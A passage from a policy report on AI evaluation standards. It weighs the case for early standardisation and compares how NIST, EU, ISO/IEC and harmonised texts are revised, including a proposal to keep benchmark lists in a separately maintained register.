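Writing a standard early can also advance the science, as the first standards for psychological tests did. The Network's institutes tried to test a model in the same way before they knew the best method. They learned how much their settings affected scores only because they tried, and that evidence can help them find a better method.

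The argument against early standards is therefore strongest against a clause that makes a specific benchmark, tool or number of attempts legally binding. It is weak against a requirement to report uncertainty or keep full records. A requirement to check for cheating falls in between, because the need for it is clear but the best way to do it keeps changing.

### How the texts can change

| Text | Who can revise it | Timetable |
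|---|---|---|
| NIST guidelines | NIST, usually after public comment | NIST decides |
| The Network's guidance | The members, by agreement | The guidance sets no review date |
| EU code of practice | The Commission and the AI Office | The chairs proposed a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases |
| ISO/IEC technical specification | The committee, by ballot | Normally a review after three years |
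| ISO/IEC international standard | National standards bodies, by ballot | A review at least every five years |
| Harmonised standard | CEN or CENELEC; the Commission then cites the new version | Depends on both steps |

A NIST guideline should be the easiest to correct, because NIST doesn't need other countries' votes to revise it. But the unchanged ranking of topics shows that an agency may not revise a text even when it can.

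The EU code leaves much of the updating to companies. Signatories must revise their safety frameworks as needed to keep them at least state of the art, and record what changed, why and when. A company can therefore adopt a better method without waiting for an amendment to the code.

Harmonised standards carry the greatest risk of preserving a mistake. If researchers found a fault in a cited test method, companies could keep claiming the presumption of compliance until the reference in the Official Journal changed, unless an authority rebutted the presumption in a particular case. A committee can start revising a standard before its scheduled review, but it still needs agreement on the new text.

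Revising evaluation methods too often can cause problems. The chairs of the EU code wanted a regular schedule partly so that companies could plan, and a regulator that changed the test every few months would struggle to compare this year's models with last year's. A two-year review would suit rules on sample sizes or reporting, but it may be too slow for the choice of benchmarks, since OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months.

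A standards body could keep the rules for choosing and reporting tests in the main document and list suitable benchmarks in a separate register. Technical staff could then remove a faulty benchmark without reopening the standard. The register would need a budget as well as an owner, because checking benchmarks is expensive. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 individual reviews by experienced engineers and covered little more than a quarter of the problems.
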